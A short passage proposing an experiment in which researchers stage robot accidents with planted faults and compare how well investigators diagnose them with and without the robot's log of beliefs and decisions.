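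An experiment could show how much a log of reasons helps an investigator, which a record of safe behaviour would not show, however long it was. Winfield and Jirotka have proposed staging robot accidents with volunteers, and researchers could do this using faults they had planted. One group of investigators would get only video and the robot's past record, while another would also get its log of beliefs and decisions. Each group would name the fault and predict what the robot would do in a new situation, and the researchers could then put the robot in that situation to test the predictions.
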